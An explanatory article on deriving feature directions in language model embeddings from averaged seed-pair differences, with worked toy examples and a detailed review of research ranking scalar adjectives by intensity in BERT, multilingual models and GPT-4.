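# Finding a feature direction in language model embeddings from seed pairs

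## How subtracting and averaging vectors gives a direction

A feature direction is a direction in a language model's vector space along which one property of text varies, such as formality. To find one, a researcher picks a few pairs of texts that differ mainly in that property, subtracts the vector of one member from the vector of the other, and averages the differences. The researcher can then score new text by how closely its vector lines up with the average. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi et al., 2016), an early and much-copied example, combined differences such as *she* minus *he* and *woman* minus *man* into a single gender direction. Social scientists and cognitive scientists have since used much the same arithmetic for properties such as the danger of animals and the wealth that clothes suggest.

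### Embeddings, layers and angles

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent a word, a phrase or a longer text. A vector of two or three numbers can be drawn as an arrow. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Training gives similar vectors to texts that occur in similar contexts, so the distances and angles between vectors carry information about meaning. A single number in the list usually can't be interpreted by itself, and a property like formality tends to be spread over many of them.

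The older kind, the static embedding, gives each word one fixed vector. Programs such as word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce embeddings of this kind. Teaching slides from Stanford University show the drawback with the word *bank*, which has the same vector in a sentence about a picnic by the river as in one about withdrawing cash.

A word's contextual embedding differs from sentence to sentence. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, gives each word or piece of a word a starting vector and passes it through 12 or 24 layers, each of which adjusts the vector using the rest of the sentence. The vector can be read after any layer, so *bank* has a dozen or more vectors in each sentence, and a researcher has to choose among them or average them. In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) average the vectors from the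 top four layers, then average the results over all the sentences they collected for a word.

An output embedding is the single vector that an embedding model returns for a whole text, often over the internet. The user does not see the model's layers. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used output embeddings from models including OpenAI's ada-002 (1,536 numbers per vector) and Google's text-embedding-004 (768).

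To compare two vectors, we first compute their dot product by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For (3, 1, 2) and (0, 2, 0), that gives 0 + 2 + 0 = 2. The length of a vector is the square root of its dot product with itself, so (3, 1, 2) has length √14, about 3.74. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by both lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The projection of a text's vector onto a direction is their dot product divided by the length of the direction only. It measures how far the text's vector reaches along that direction.

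### The method and a small example

Write v(x) for the embedding of a text x, and let each seed pair consist of a text aᵢ with more of the property and a text bᵢ with less. For N pairs the feature direction and the score are

d = (1/N) Σ (v(aᵢ) − v(bᵢ))

score(x) = cos(v(x), d)

In *Representation of Lexical Stylistic Features in Language Models' Embedding Space*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2023) use this method with seven seed pairs for each property they study.

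This example uses an invented space with three axes to show the steps. The first axis represents topic (high values mean family), the second formality, and the third text length. In real models, axes don't correspond to features this neatly.

| Casual member | Formal member | Formal minus casual |
|---|---|---|
| dad (4, 1, 0) | father (4, 3, 1) | (0, 2, 1) |
| yeah (0, 1, 3) | yes (1, 3, 3) | (1, 2, 0) |
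| help (1, 0, 4) | assist (0, 2, 3) | (−1, 2, −1) |
| | Average | (0, 2, 0) |

*Dad* and *father* have the same topic value, so subtracting one vector from the other leaves 0 for topic, 2 for formality and an unwanted 1 for length. The other two pairs leave different unwanted values. The unwanted values from all three pairs sum to zero, so the average points along the formality axis alone.

We can now score two words from outside the seed set. *Kids*, at (3, 1, 2), has a dot product of 2 with the direction, so its score is 2 / (3.74 × 2), or 0.27. *Children*, at (3, 2, 2), has a dot product of 4, so its score is 4 / (4.12 × 2), or 0.49. The method correctly ranks *children* as the more formal word.

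A text's cosine also depends on what it contains besides formality, because that other content lengthens the vector and moves the cosine towards zero. The 0.27 is therefore not an amount of formality. *Yeah* scores 0.32 in the same space and *help* scores 0, although all three words are casual. Comparisons are safest between texts that mean nearly the same thing, and Lyu and colleagues test their directions on such comparisons.

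Cosine and projection can also disagree about order. Take a third text at (6, 2, 6). Its projection is 2, level with *children* and twice that of *kids*, whose projection is 1. Its cosine is only 0.23, below both. The reason is that the cosine equals the projection divided by the length of the text's own vector: the third text has as much formality as *children* but far more of everything else. Lyu and colleagues use the cosine, while Erk and Apidianaki use the projection. When all the text vectors have length one the two scores are identical. Otherwise the choice can change the ranking, and neither is right in general, since it depends on whether the length of a vector has anything to do with the property. (Cosines have a separate problem in models with strong anisotropy, the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone.)

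### What averaging removes and what it leaves

One pair is not enough because, as Bolukbasi and colleagues note, individual word pairs do not always behave as expected. Each of their ten gender pairs, taken alone, predicted the gender that crowd workers associated with a word about 80 to 90% of the time.

Suppose each difference vector is the sum of a part s that all pairs share and a leftover eᵢ specific to that pair. The average difference vector is then s plus the average leftover. If the leftovers are independent and have no preferred direction, their average shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs, so using four times as many pairs roughly halves it.

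The estimated direction is more accurate when the leftovers are small. Let r be the typical length of a leftover divided by the length of s. In a space with many dimensions, a random leftover is nearly perpendicular to s, so the cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is about 1/√(1 + r²/N). If the leftovers are three times as long as s (r = 3), the cosine is 0.32 with one pair, 0.66 with seven and 0.96 with a hundred.

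Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of settling in the internal vectors of Meta's Llama 2, in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They computed average differences for steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal vectors to change its output. Directions computed from 5 to 30 samples varied widely between draws. With 200 to 500 samples, directions from repeated draws had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Their samples were questions with two opposed answers. Hand-picked word pairs may well be less noisy, so these counts do not carry over directly to seed words.

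Averaging can also be justified without any assumption about noise. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that if the same vector d is added to every v(bᵢ) to approximate v(aᵢ), the average difference is the choice of d with the smallest mean squared error. For a finite set of pairs, you can show this by setting the derivative of Σ ‖v(aᵢ) − v(bᵢ) − d‖² with respect to d to zero and solving for d. The result only concerns the average error, so the direction can still be badly off for a particular pair.

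Averaging does not remove a difference that runs the same way in every pair. If each formal member of the toy example is one unit longer, the differences become (0, 2, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 2, 0). Their average is (0, 2, 1), and a thousand more pairs of the same kind would not remove the length component. This tilt towards length reverses the ranking of *yeah* and *children*, which now score 0.71 and 0.65 but scored 0.32 and 0.49 on the untilted direction.

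Text length strongly affects some real embeddings. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the mean cosine similarity between them at each length. From ten words to 150, the mean rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE, a model made for comparing sentences. It hardly changed under a third model, mpnet. They compared texts with each other, not with a feature direction, but when length affects a model's embeddings this strongly, it will also affect any direction computed from seeds that differ in length. In five of the seven formality seed pairs used by Lyu and colleagues, the formal member has fewer words (*decade* for *ten years*, *foremost* for *first of all*), and in the other two the count is equal, so their formality direction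 may point slightly towards shorter text.

The effect of word frequency is harder to spot because it isn't visible in the pairs themselves. In *Double-Hard Debias*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained GloVe twice, the second time on a corpus in which they had duplicated sentences containing *boy*, which changed the word's frequency but not its contexts. The length of the *boy*–*girl* difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man*–*woman*, and its cosine similarity with the other gender differences also shifted noticeably. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that frequency also affects scoring. In GloVe, a gender score built from lists of female and male words changes steadily with frequency, so that the most common words score as male and rarer ones as female. Formal words are mostly rarer than their casual counterparts, so a formality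 direction may partly reflect frequency too.

### Why pair the seeds at all

The sum in the formula can be split:

(1/N) Σ (v(aᵢ) − v(bᵢ)) = (1/N) Σ v(aᵢ) − (1/N) Σ v(bᵢ)

The average of the differences equals the difference between the two group averages, as noted by Feuerstein and colleagues and by Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*. In the toy example, the formal words average (1.67, 2.67, 2.33) and the casual words average (1.67, 0.67, 2.33), so the difference is again (0, 2, 0). Scrambling the pairs doesn't change this result. *Father* minus *yeah* is (4, 2, −2), *yes* minus *help* is (0, 3, −1), and *assist* minus *dad* is (−4, 1, 3), and the average of these differences is still (0, 2, 0).

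So pairing doesn't change the arithmetic, but it helps when choosing the words because it makes both groups cover the same topics. If we replace *father* with a formal word from another field, such as *respiratory* at (0, 3, 1), only the casual group covers family. The direction becomes (−1.33, 2, 0), and the casual *yeah* (0.26) now scores higher than *children* (0). The effect can be large in real models. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately drew about 90% of their examples from one topic cluster, and a direction made from group averages had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic.

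Pairs also make it possible to check whether the individual differences point in a similar direction to their average, which group averages alone cannot show. In the toy example, the differences from the three proper pairs have cosines of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.82 with their average, whereas those from the scrambled pairs have 0.41, 0.95 and 0.20. Wide scatter among well-matched pairs suggests that the model has no single direction for the property. Across 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour, Braun and colleagues found that the sets whose differences agreed most with their average gave the most effective directions for steering.

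In one common variant, the pairing does affect the result. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, scale each difference to length one before averaging, so that a pair whose members lie far apart counts no more than any other. The average can then no longer be computed by subtracting one group's average from the other's. With scaling, the proper toy pairs average (0.01, 0.87, 0.01) and the scrambled pairs average (0.01, 0.52, −0.05), which is shorter and slightly tilted.

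### Three kinds of seed pair

What a direction measures depends on what the members of each pair share. The words in a paraphrase pair, such as *dad* and *father*, mean nearly the same thing but differ in style. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's cancels most of the shared meaning, so the result is a fair estimate of the style difference.

With antonym pairs, the direction runs from one opposite to the other. For danger, Erk and Apidianaki cite the seed words *safe*, *harmless* and *calm* at one end and *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening* at the other. A text that scores in the middle may be moderately dangerous or may have nothing to do with danger. Antonyms also tend to differ in more than the intended property, since dangerous things are mostly unpleasant as well. Paraphrases match more closely in their other properties, but no paraphrase of *dangerous* means *safe*, so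 antonyms are often the only option for properties of things rather than of wording. For the intensity of adjectives, pairs from the same side of a scale can be used, like *good* and *awesome*.

Extreme pairs come from the two ends of an ordered collection. For example, Feuerstein and colleagues take the earliest and the latest of a series of presidential speeches. Such texts may not share a topic, and the direction also captures whatever else changed over the period, from the wars in the news to the party in power. They also ran the analysis separately for each party to remove the effect of party.

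The contrasting example in a pair matters as much as the one that shows the property. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues give the example of "This film is wonderful", which can be paired with "This film is awful" or "This film lasts two hours". The first pair contrasts praise with blame, and the second contrasts praise with no judgement. Either could be taken to give a "positive sentiment" direction, but the two directions may differ.

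### Geometric probing and trained classifiers

Geometric probing tests what embeddings encode using only vector arithmetic. More often, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from embeddings. If the probe does well on text it has not seen, they conclude that the embeddings contain the property. But a probe has its own trainable parameters, and with enough of them it can learn the task itself.

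*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this, called selectivity. Its main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word one of 45 tags such as noun or verb. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so *cat* might always be tagged as an adverb. Because these tags have no basis in grammar, a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

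On vectors from the first layer of ELMo, a contextual model that preceded BERT, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the network could have memorised nearly all of them. Comparisons between layers also depend on the measure used. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so it is unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

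When selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe relied on relevant structure or on something spurious, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so a low score does not show that the property is missing. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the measure, reporting that control-task accuracy drops sharply when the vectors come from a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the embeddings as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Researchers still use such controls. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies them to probes on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

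A feature direction leaves much less room for memorising, because the seed pairs and embeddings fully determine the average. Lyu and colleagues give this as the advantage of geometric probing, which needs no annotated training data and uses no external model that could learn the task. Feuerstein and colleagues add a check similar to a control task. They assign randomly chosen texts to the "early" and "late" groups regardless of date. A direction built from these groups should order the remaining texts no better than chance.

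Lyu and colleagues describe their method as working "without any supervision", which is too strong. Somebody has to know which member of each seed pair is more formal, so the seven pairs are labelled examples. Labels also determined the choice of model and layer. Lyu and colleagues tried well over a hundred combinations and kept whichever did best on a labelled validation set. They reported its accuracy on a separate test set, so this selection did not inflate the reported accuracy.

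Using labels to pick one option out of 128 is a weak form of supervision. It takes seven bits of information from the labels, whereas a linear probe on vectors of 1,024 numbers adjusts at least 1,024 weights. The difference from a label-free method is small when the question is whether a property is present somewhere in a model. It matters more to a user who has no labelled data and must guess the layer, because the published accuracy is for the best layer, not a typical one. Users of output embeddings don't have to choose a layer, but they still have to choose a model.

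## Ranking adjectives by intensity in BERT

Scalar adjectives describe the same quality at different strengths. For example, *pretty*, *beautiful* and *gorgeous* all praise how something looks, and most English speakers would rank them in that order, from weakest to strongest. In 2020, two researchers built on work with older embeddings to recover such rankings from BERT using little more than subtraction.

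### Forerunners

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that the difference between two word vectors can represent a grammatical or semantic relation. In their vectors, *apple* minus *apples* was close to *car* minus *cars*, and *king* minus *man* plus *woman* was near *queen*.

Kim and de Marneffe (2013), in *Deriving adjectival scales from continuous space word representations*, reasoned that half of such a difference should represent half of the change in meaning. They took static embeddings of 1,600 numbers from a recurrent neural network, an older kind of language model, and looked up the words nearest to points on the line between two adjectives. The word nearest to the midpoint of *good* and *best* was *better*. They found *angry*, *unhappy* and *pleased* at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way from *furious* to *happy*. Other lines gave less orderly results. *Worse*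 came fourth at the midpoint of *bad* and *worst*, behind *terrible*, *great* and *horrible*, and *sticky* was the nearest word three quarters of the way from *cold* to *hot*. Each line also applied only to the two adjectives it connected.

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) took its gender direction from the differences between the words in ten pairs, using their principal component (the direction along which they vary most). Later work mostly uses the average difference. The ten differences were not parallel, partly because words like *man* have other uses, as in *man the station*. Even so, the ranking of occupations given by the single pair *she* and *he* correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of gender stereotypes.

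### Scales, sentences and seeds

Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2020), in *BERT Knows Punta Cana is not just beautiful, it's gorgeous*, applied this arithmetic to contextual embeddings. A full scale of adjectives might run from *horrible* through *bad* and *good* to *awesome*. They used half-scales, which stop at the middle, so *horrible* and *awesome* are never ranked against each other. Each seed pair consists of the words at the two ends of a half-scale, such as *pretty* and *gorgeous*.

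They tested on three existing datasets. DeMelo has 87 half-scales and 548 pairs of adjectives, taken from the lexical database WordNet and ranked by annotators (*soft*, *quiet*, *inaudible*, *silent*). Crowd has 79 half-scales and 330 pairs, which crowd workers grouped and ranked (*fine*, *remarkable*, *spectacular*). Wilkinson is the smallest, with 21 half-scales and 61 pairs (*damp*, *moist*, *wet*).

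A contextual embedding depends on the whole sentence, so comparing *pretty* in one sentence with *gorgeous* in another would mix intensity with other differences between the sentences. Garí Soler and Apidianaki therefore collected sentences containing any adjective from a scale and replaced it with each of the others. The replacements don't always fit, because *warm* means slightly hot in "warm weather" but friendly in "warm smile". They used an earlier model, context2vec, to score how well each adjective fitted, and kept the ten sentences per scale whose scores varied least. These sentences came from ukWaC, a corpus of web pages. For comparison, they made a second set from Flickr image captions and a third from randomly chosen ukWaC sentences.

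Write v(a, c) for BERT's vector for adjective a in sentence c. With S scales and ten sentences per scale, the intensity direction is

d = (1/S) Σₛ (1/10) Σ_c (v(extremeₛ, c) − v(mildₛ, c))

The inner sum averages out some of the effect of individual sentences, and the outer sum averages out some of what is specific to each scale. The method ranks adjectives by their cosine similarity to d, treating a higher similarity as greater intensity. Ranking by dot product gave very similar results.

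The seeds always came from a different dataset than the test scales. To test on Crowd, for example, Garí Soler and Apidianaki built the direction from DeMelo or Wilkinson. They dropped every seed scale whose mildest or most extreme word also occurred in Crowd, so that overlap between seed and test words could not inflate the direction's score.

### Accuracy on the three datasets

Pairwise accuracy is the share of adjective pairs for which a method's ranking matches the annotators' (the first adjective is weaker than, stronger than or equal to the second). The table gives the best result that Garí Soler and Apidianaki report for each method.

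| Method | DeMelo | Crowd | Wilkinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in BERT | 0.646 | 0.739 | 0.934 |
| Direction in word2vec | 0.633 | 0.657 | 0.803 |
| Word frequency | 0.575 | 0.606 | 0.754 |
| Number of senses | 0.493 | 0.658 | 0.721 |
| Cocos and colleagues (2018) | 0.653 | 0.639 | 0.754 |

The frequency baseline ranks rarer words as more intense, which puts the mildest and most extreme adjectives in the right order in 75% of the scales. Another baseline ranks words with fewer dictionary senses as more intense, and it orders those two adjectives correctly in 67% of the scales. The system by Anne Cocos and colleagues needed much more material: phrase patterns such as "X, but not Y", a lexicon with intensity scores and a large database of paraphrases.

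The BERT direction clearly leads on Crowd and Wilkinson, but Wilkinson has only 61 pairs. Its accuracy of 0.934 there means 57 correct pairs, with a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 0.97 even if we treat the pairs as independent. On DeMelo, its pairwise accuracy is slightly lower than that of Cocos and colleagues' system, and its Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, is much lower (0.431 against 0.633).

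Garí Soler and Apidianaki attribute the weak result to ties, which are adjectives that annotators judged equally intense. Ties appear in 44% of DeMelo's scales, 30% of Crowd's and none of Wilkinson's. Two cosines are almost never exactly equal, so the method ranks one adjective above the other and gets the tied pair wrong. On a scale of four adjectives with one tie, it can then get at most five of the six pairs right.

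They tried to fix this by declaring a tie whenever two cosines differed by less than 0.01. Accuracy on DeMelo went from 0.646 to 0.644, a net loss of one pair, although τ rose slightly to 0.452. The rule must have wrongly tied about as many correctly ordered pairs as it corrected tied ones. So adjectives that people consider equally strong don't reliably sit closer together along the direction than adjectives people can tell apart, at least at that threshold. Systems that use phrase patterns also have an advantage on DeMelo, because its creators used such patterns to build it. A purely pattern-based method reached a τ of 0.663 there but only 0.203 on Crowd, where it covered just 11% of the pairs.

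Choosing the sentences carefully made little difference. With DeMelo seeds, Crowd accuracy was 0.739 for both selected and random ukWaC sentences. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that BERT's vectors encode a word's intensity regardless of context. Another possibility is that the selection was poor. In a separate check on 500 pairs of sentences, context2vec picked the better-fitting sentence 59.4% of the time, while always picking the first would have been correct 50.6% of the time.

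### The choice of layer

Each BERT figure is for the best of 12 layers. With selected ukWaC sentences, the best layer was 12 for Crowd with DeMelo seeds, 6 for Wilkinson with DeMelo seeds, and 8 for DeMelo with Crowd seeds. Garí Soler and Apidianaki describe a development set for choosing the sentence filter but none for choosing the layer. They appear to have chosen the layer by its score on the test data, which makes BERT look somewhat better than it would to a user who had to choose a layer in advance. The scores for word2vec and the frequency baseline did not involve choosing a layer.

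Picking the best of 12 layers matters most on DeMelo, where it could easily account for BERT's lead over word2vec of 0.013, or seven pairs out of 548. With Wilkinson seeds, BERT's best layer scores lower than word2vec on DeMelo, at 0.584 against 0.593. On the other two datasets, BERT's lead looks real. Across all choices of seeds and sentences, its lowest best-layer score is 0.702 on Crowd and 0.836 on Wilkinson, each above word2vec's highest score on the same dataset. Accuracy also follows a fairly orderly pattern across layers for the pair *awesome* and *good*, improving after layer 3 and peaking in one of the last four layers.

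### Why subtraction beats similarity to the strongest word

A simpler method ranks adjectives by how similar each one is to the strongest word on its scale. If *gorgeous* is the extreme, *beautiful* should be closer to it than *pretty* is. Garí Soler and Apidianaki tried this first and got 0.591 on DeMelo, 0.646 on Crowd and 0.913 on Wilkinson.

These scores cover fewer pairs because the extreme word is used as the reference and left out of the ranking. Only 23 of Wilkinson's 61 pairs remain, so the score of 0.913 means 21 correct pairs and is hardly distinguishable from the direction's 0.934. The gap on Crowd is more convincing, at 0.646 against the direction's 0.739. The frequency baseline scores almost the same on the reduced set (0.608) as on the full one (0.606), so the reduced set does not seem to be harder.

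Subtracting *pretty* from *gorgeous* is usually explained as removing the meaning of beauty and leaving intensity. It does remove beauty, but every word on the scale shares that meaning, so it should raise all their similarities by roughly the same amount and barely affect the ranking. Anything else that the extreme word shares with only some of the others can distort the ranking.

In an invented space with axes for beauty, intensity and informality, *pretty* is at (4, 1, 2), *beautiful* at (4, 2, −1) and *gorgeous* at (4, 3, 2). *Pretty* has a cosine of 0.93 with *gorgeous*, and *beautiful* only 0.81, because *pretty* and *gorgeous* are both informal. Ranking by similarity to *gorgeous* therefore wrongly makes *pretty* stronger than *beautiful*. Subtracting *pretty* from *gorgeous* gives the direction (0, 2, 0), since in this example a single pair is enough to cancel the informality. The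 cosines with that direction are 0.22 for *pretty* and 0.44 for *beautiful*, so *beautiful* correctly ranks as stronger.

### One pair is nearly enough

The method does not need a whole dataset of seeds. Garí Soler and Apidianaki also built directions from a single pair, either *awesome* minus *good* or *horrible* minus *bad*, and from five pairs, which added *ancient*/*old*, *gorgeous*/*pretty* and *hideous*/*ugly* to those two. The BERT rows below use the selected ukWaC sentences.

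| Seeds | DeMelo | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, *awesome*/*good* | 0.653 | 0.709 |
| BERT, *horrible*/*bad* | 0.611 | 0.648 |
| BERT, five pairs | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| BERT, another dataset | 0.646 | 0.739 |
| word2vec, *awesome*/*good* | 0.602 | 0.624 |
| word2vec, *horrible*/*bad* | 0.613 | 0.661 |
| word2vec, five pairs | 0.641 | 0.688 |
| word2vec, another dataset | 0.633 | 0.657 |

With only the seed pair *awesome* and *good*, BERT slightly exceeded the whole-dataset result on DeMelo and came within three points of it on Crowd. With random sentences, the same pair reached 0.659 on DeMelo, the best result on that dataset. Using one sentence instead of ten lowered the score slightly on DeMelo (to 0.651) and more on Crowd (to 0.682).

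A single difference vector can be mostly noise, as argued earlier, and still rank most adjectives correctly. An error in the direction changes the order of two adjectives only if they differ along that error, and adjectives from the same scale, placed in the same sentence, differ in little besides intensity.

The single-pair test is also a little easier than the dataset test. Garí Soler and Apidianaki left Wilkinson out because the seeds come from it, but they don't mention removing shared words from the other two datasets. Their description of DeMelo mentions a half-scale from *good* to *awesome*. The effect is probably small, because no scale has more than eight adjectives, which form at most 28 of DeMelo's 548 pairs.

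### Is the direction "pure and general"?

In BERT, the difference vector from the positive seed pair, *good* and *awesome*, scores four points higher on DeMelo and six points higher on Crowd than the vector from the negative pair, *bad* and *horrible*. This gap counts against Garí Soler and Apidianaki's conclusion that the difference vector is a "pure and general representation of intensity". *Horrible* intensifies *bad* much as *awesome* intensifies *good*, so a pure representation of intensity should score about the same with either pair.

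Sentiment does not seem to fully explain the gap between the two seed pairs. If *awesome* minus *good* is s + p and *horrible* minus *bad* is s − p, where s is intensity and p is positivity, each pair should do better on scales of its own sign. But DeMelo is almost perfectly balanced (51% of the adjectives found in sentiment lexicons are positive), so the two pairs should perform about equally there, and they don't. Crowd leans positive, at 61%, which might account for some of its larger gap. Mixing positive and negative seeds should also help, because p cancels in the average. The five mixed pairs do beat both single pairs in word2vec, but in BERT they do no better than *awesome* and *good*.

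Word frequency could also explain the difference, since *good* and *awesome* are more common than *bad* and *horrible*, and models tend to learn better vectors for common words. But word2vec also learns from word counts, and the negative pair works better there, so Garí Soler and Apidianaki leave the reversal unexplained. With only one positive and one negative pair, the cause may be these four particular words. We could learn much more by testing a dozen pairs of each kind and scoring them separately on positive and negative scales.

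Word frequency could also make the direction less pure. *Good* is about 28 times as common as *awesome*, and *bad* about 16 times as common as *horrible*. Most seed pairs share this imbalance, so averaging won't remove it, and the direction probably points partly towards rarer words. The direction beats the frequency baseline by 13 points on Crowd, so it can't capture only frequency. But nobody tested how much of the score would remain with seed pairs matched for frequency.

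Garí Soler and Apidianaki (2021), in *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking*, tested the direction on a harder task, separating scalar adjectives, which vary in intensity, from relational ones. Relational adjectives such as *wooden* and *chemical* classify things and have no intensity, so we don't call a table "very wooden". If the direction represented only intensity, strong adjectives should have clearly positive cosines with it, mild ones clearly negative cosines, and relational ones cosines near zero. They took 443 scalar and 443 relational adjectives and looked for a cutoff in the absolute cosine that would separate the two groups. Accuracy was 0.549, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. A classifier trained on the full BERT vectors reached 0.946, and even similarity to the word *good* gave 0.888. In this experiment they did choose the layer on a development set.

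BERT's vectors therefore distinguish adjectives that vary in intensity from those that don't very well, but the intensity direction doesn't. It gives *wooden* a meaningless score, and it can order *warm* and *scalding* once someone has put them on the same scale.

The claim that the direction is general holds up better, since directions from one dataset rank scales in another without shared seed words. But seeds from Wilkinson, the smallest dataset, barely beat word frequency on DeMelo (0.584 against 0.575). A recent experiment also suggests that the direction does not generalize to every kind of order. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) fitted separate directions for size adjectives from *tiny* to *gigantic*, for the digits and for the months in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. The adjectives lay roughly along a line, but the three directions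 were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.2 and 0.2 at every layer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because directions fitted to ten digits or twelve months in a space of over a thousand dimensions are noisy, and noisy directions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway.

### Answering questions indirectly

If somebody asks "Was it a good ad?", the reply "It was a great ad" means yes. Garí Soler and Apidianaki tested their direction on 123 such exchanges, which Marie-Catherine de Marneffe and colleagues collected in 2010. Their rule predicts yes if the adjective in the answer is at least as intense as the one in the question, and no if it is weaker. If the answer contains a negation, the prediction is reversed.

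With seeds from Wilkinson, the rule got 91 exchanges right, an accuracy of 0.740. Always predicting yes gets 85 right, an accuracy of 0.691. The margin is larger on F1 averaged over the two answers (0.725 against 0.409), which penalises never predicting no. Accuracy was lower with other seeds. It was 0.715 with *awesome* and *good*, and 0.675 with seeds from Crowd, which is worse than always predicting yes.

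Seven years earlier, Kim and de Marneffe had reported an accuracy of 0.728 on 125 exchanges, which is also 91 correct answers. Two of those exchanges were labelled uncertain. Their system output "uncertain" only when a word fell exactly on a boundary, so it very likely got both wrong. If so, the two systems did equally well on the other 123 exchanges, and BERT's score is higher because it leaves out those two.

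Their seeds may suit this task better. To judge the answer "I think he's young" to the question "Is Obama qualified?", they found an antonym of *qualified*, *unqualified*, and checked which of the two was closer to *young*. An intensity direction doesn't contrast an adjective with its antonym. If the question is whether an idea is good and the answer is that it's terrible, a direction that measured intensity perfectly would lead the rule to predict yes, because *terrible* is more intense than *good*.

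### French, Spanish and Greek

Because a single seed pair works so well, the method takes little work to apply to another language. Garí Soler and Apidianaki had the DeMelo and Wilkinson datasets translated in 2021 and tested BERT-type models trained for each language, using only the equivalents of *perfect* and *good* as seeds (*parfait* and *bon* in French, *perfecto* and *bueno* in Spanish). In the table, "many pairs" means seeds from the other dataset, and the fastText column gives the better result from the two seed choices.

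| Test scales | BERT, one pair | BERT, many pairs | fastText | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMelo, English | 0.651 | 0.586 | 0.637 | 0.575 |
| DeMelo, French | 0.610 | 0.515 | 0.573 | 0.602 |
| DeMelo, Spanish | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| DeMelo, Greek | 0.564 | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.596 |
| Wilkinson, English | 0.852 | 0.918 | 0.852 | 0.754 |
| Wilkinson, French | 0.612 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.567 |
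| Wilkinson, Spanish | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.712 | 0.576 |
| Wilkinson, Greek | 0.618 | 0.750 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

Results on DeMelo are about as good in Spanish as in English. Results for French and Greek are much weaker, and on the Greek version of DeMelo word frequency beats every direction. Ties explain some of the French result, since 58% of the French DeMelo scales contain one. Translation may also contribute, because the order comes from English speakers' judgements and a French translation may differ in strength from the English word.

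A multilingual BERT mostly did worse than the single-language models, although it gave the best result on the French version of Wilkinson (0.701). Its vocabulary comes mainly from English, so it splits words in other languages into arbitrary pieces, such as *fantástico* into *fant* and *ástico*.

These results again come from the best layer in each test. The best layers in the four French tests were 1, 3, 6 and 7, whereas in the 2020 tests of English BERT they were mostly in the upper half of the model. A layer that works for English may therefore not work for a new language.

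### Larger and newer models

Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024), in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, retested the intensity direction on the base and large sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. They replaced the earlier input, which placed each adjective in the same sentence, with a bare list of the adjectives, such as *good great wonderful awesome*. They shuffled the list into ten orders and averaged each word's vectors.

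The lists are not natural English, but they often worked better than sentences. On Wilkinson, BERT-base's score rose from 0.902 with sentences to 0.967 with lists, or 59 of the 61 pairs, and on Crowd, RoBERTa-base's rose from 0.645 to 0.748. Lin and colleagues suggest that words contrast more sharply when they appear beside stronger or weaker ones, as they seem to for people. On DeMelo, however, the best score, 0.695, came from BERT-large with ordinary sentences. Model size had no consistent effect, and BERT-large scored lower than BERT-base on Wilkinson when both were given lists.

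Lin and colleagues had no access to GPT-4's internal vectors, so they tested it with prompts. They adapted these from a test they used on most models, which checked whether a phrase like "good but not awesome" was more probable than "awesome but not good". The 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.666 on DeMelo, 0.739 on Crowd and 0.852 on Wilkinson, no better overall than a direction in the far smaller BERT. BERT did much worse on the phrase test than with its vectors. BERT-base scored 0.546, 0.509 and 0.623 when the phrase template was chosen on other datasets. A model's embeddings can therefore contain an ordering that barely shows in its word predictions.

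A model can also rank adjectives correctly by intensity without drawing the inferences people draw from that order. People who hear that rain is likely often infer that it isn't certain. GPT-4 rejected at least 90% of such inferences and did worse on them than Flan-T5, a much smaller model from Google.

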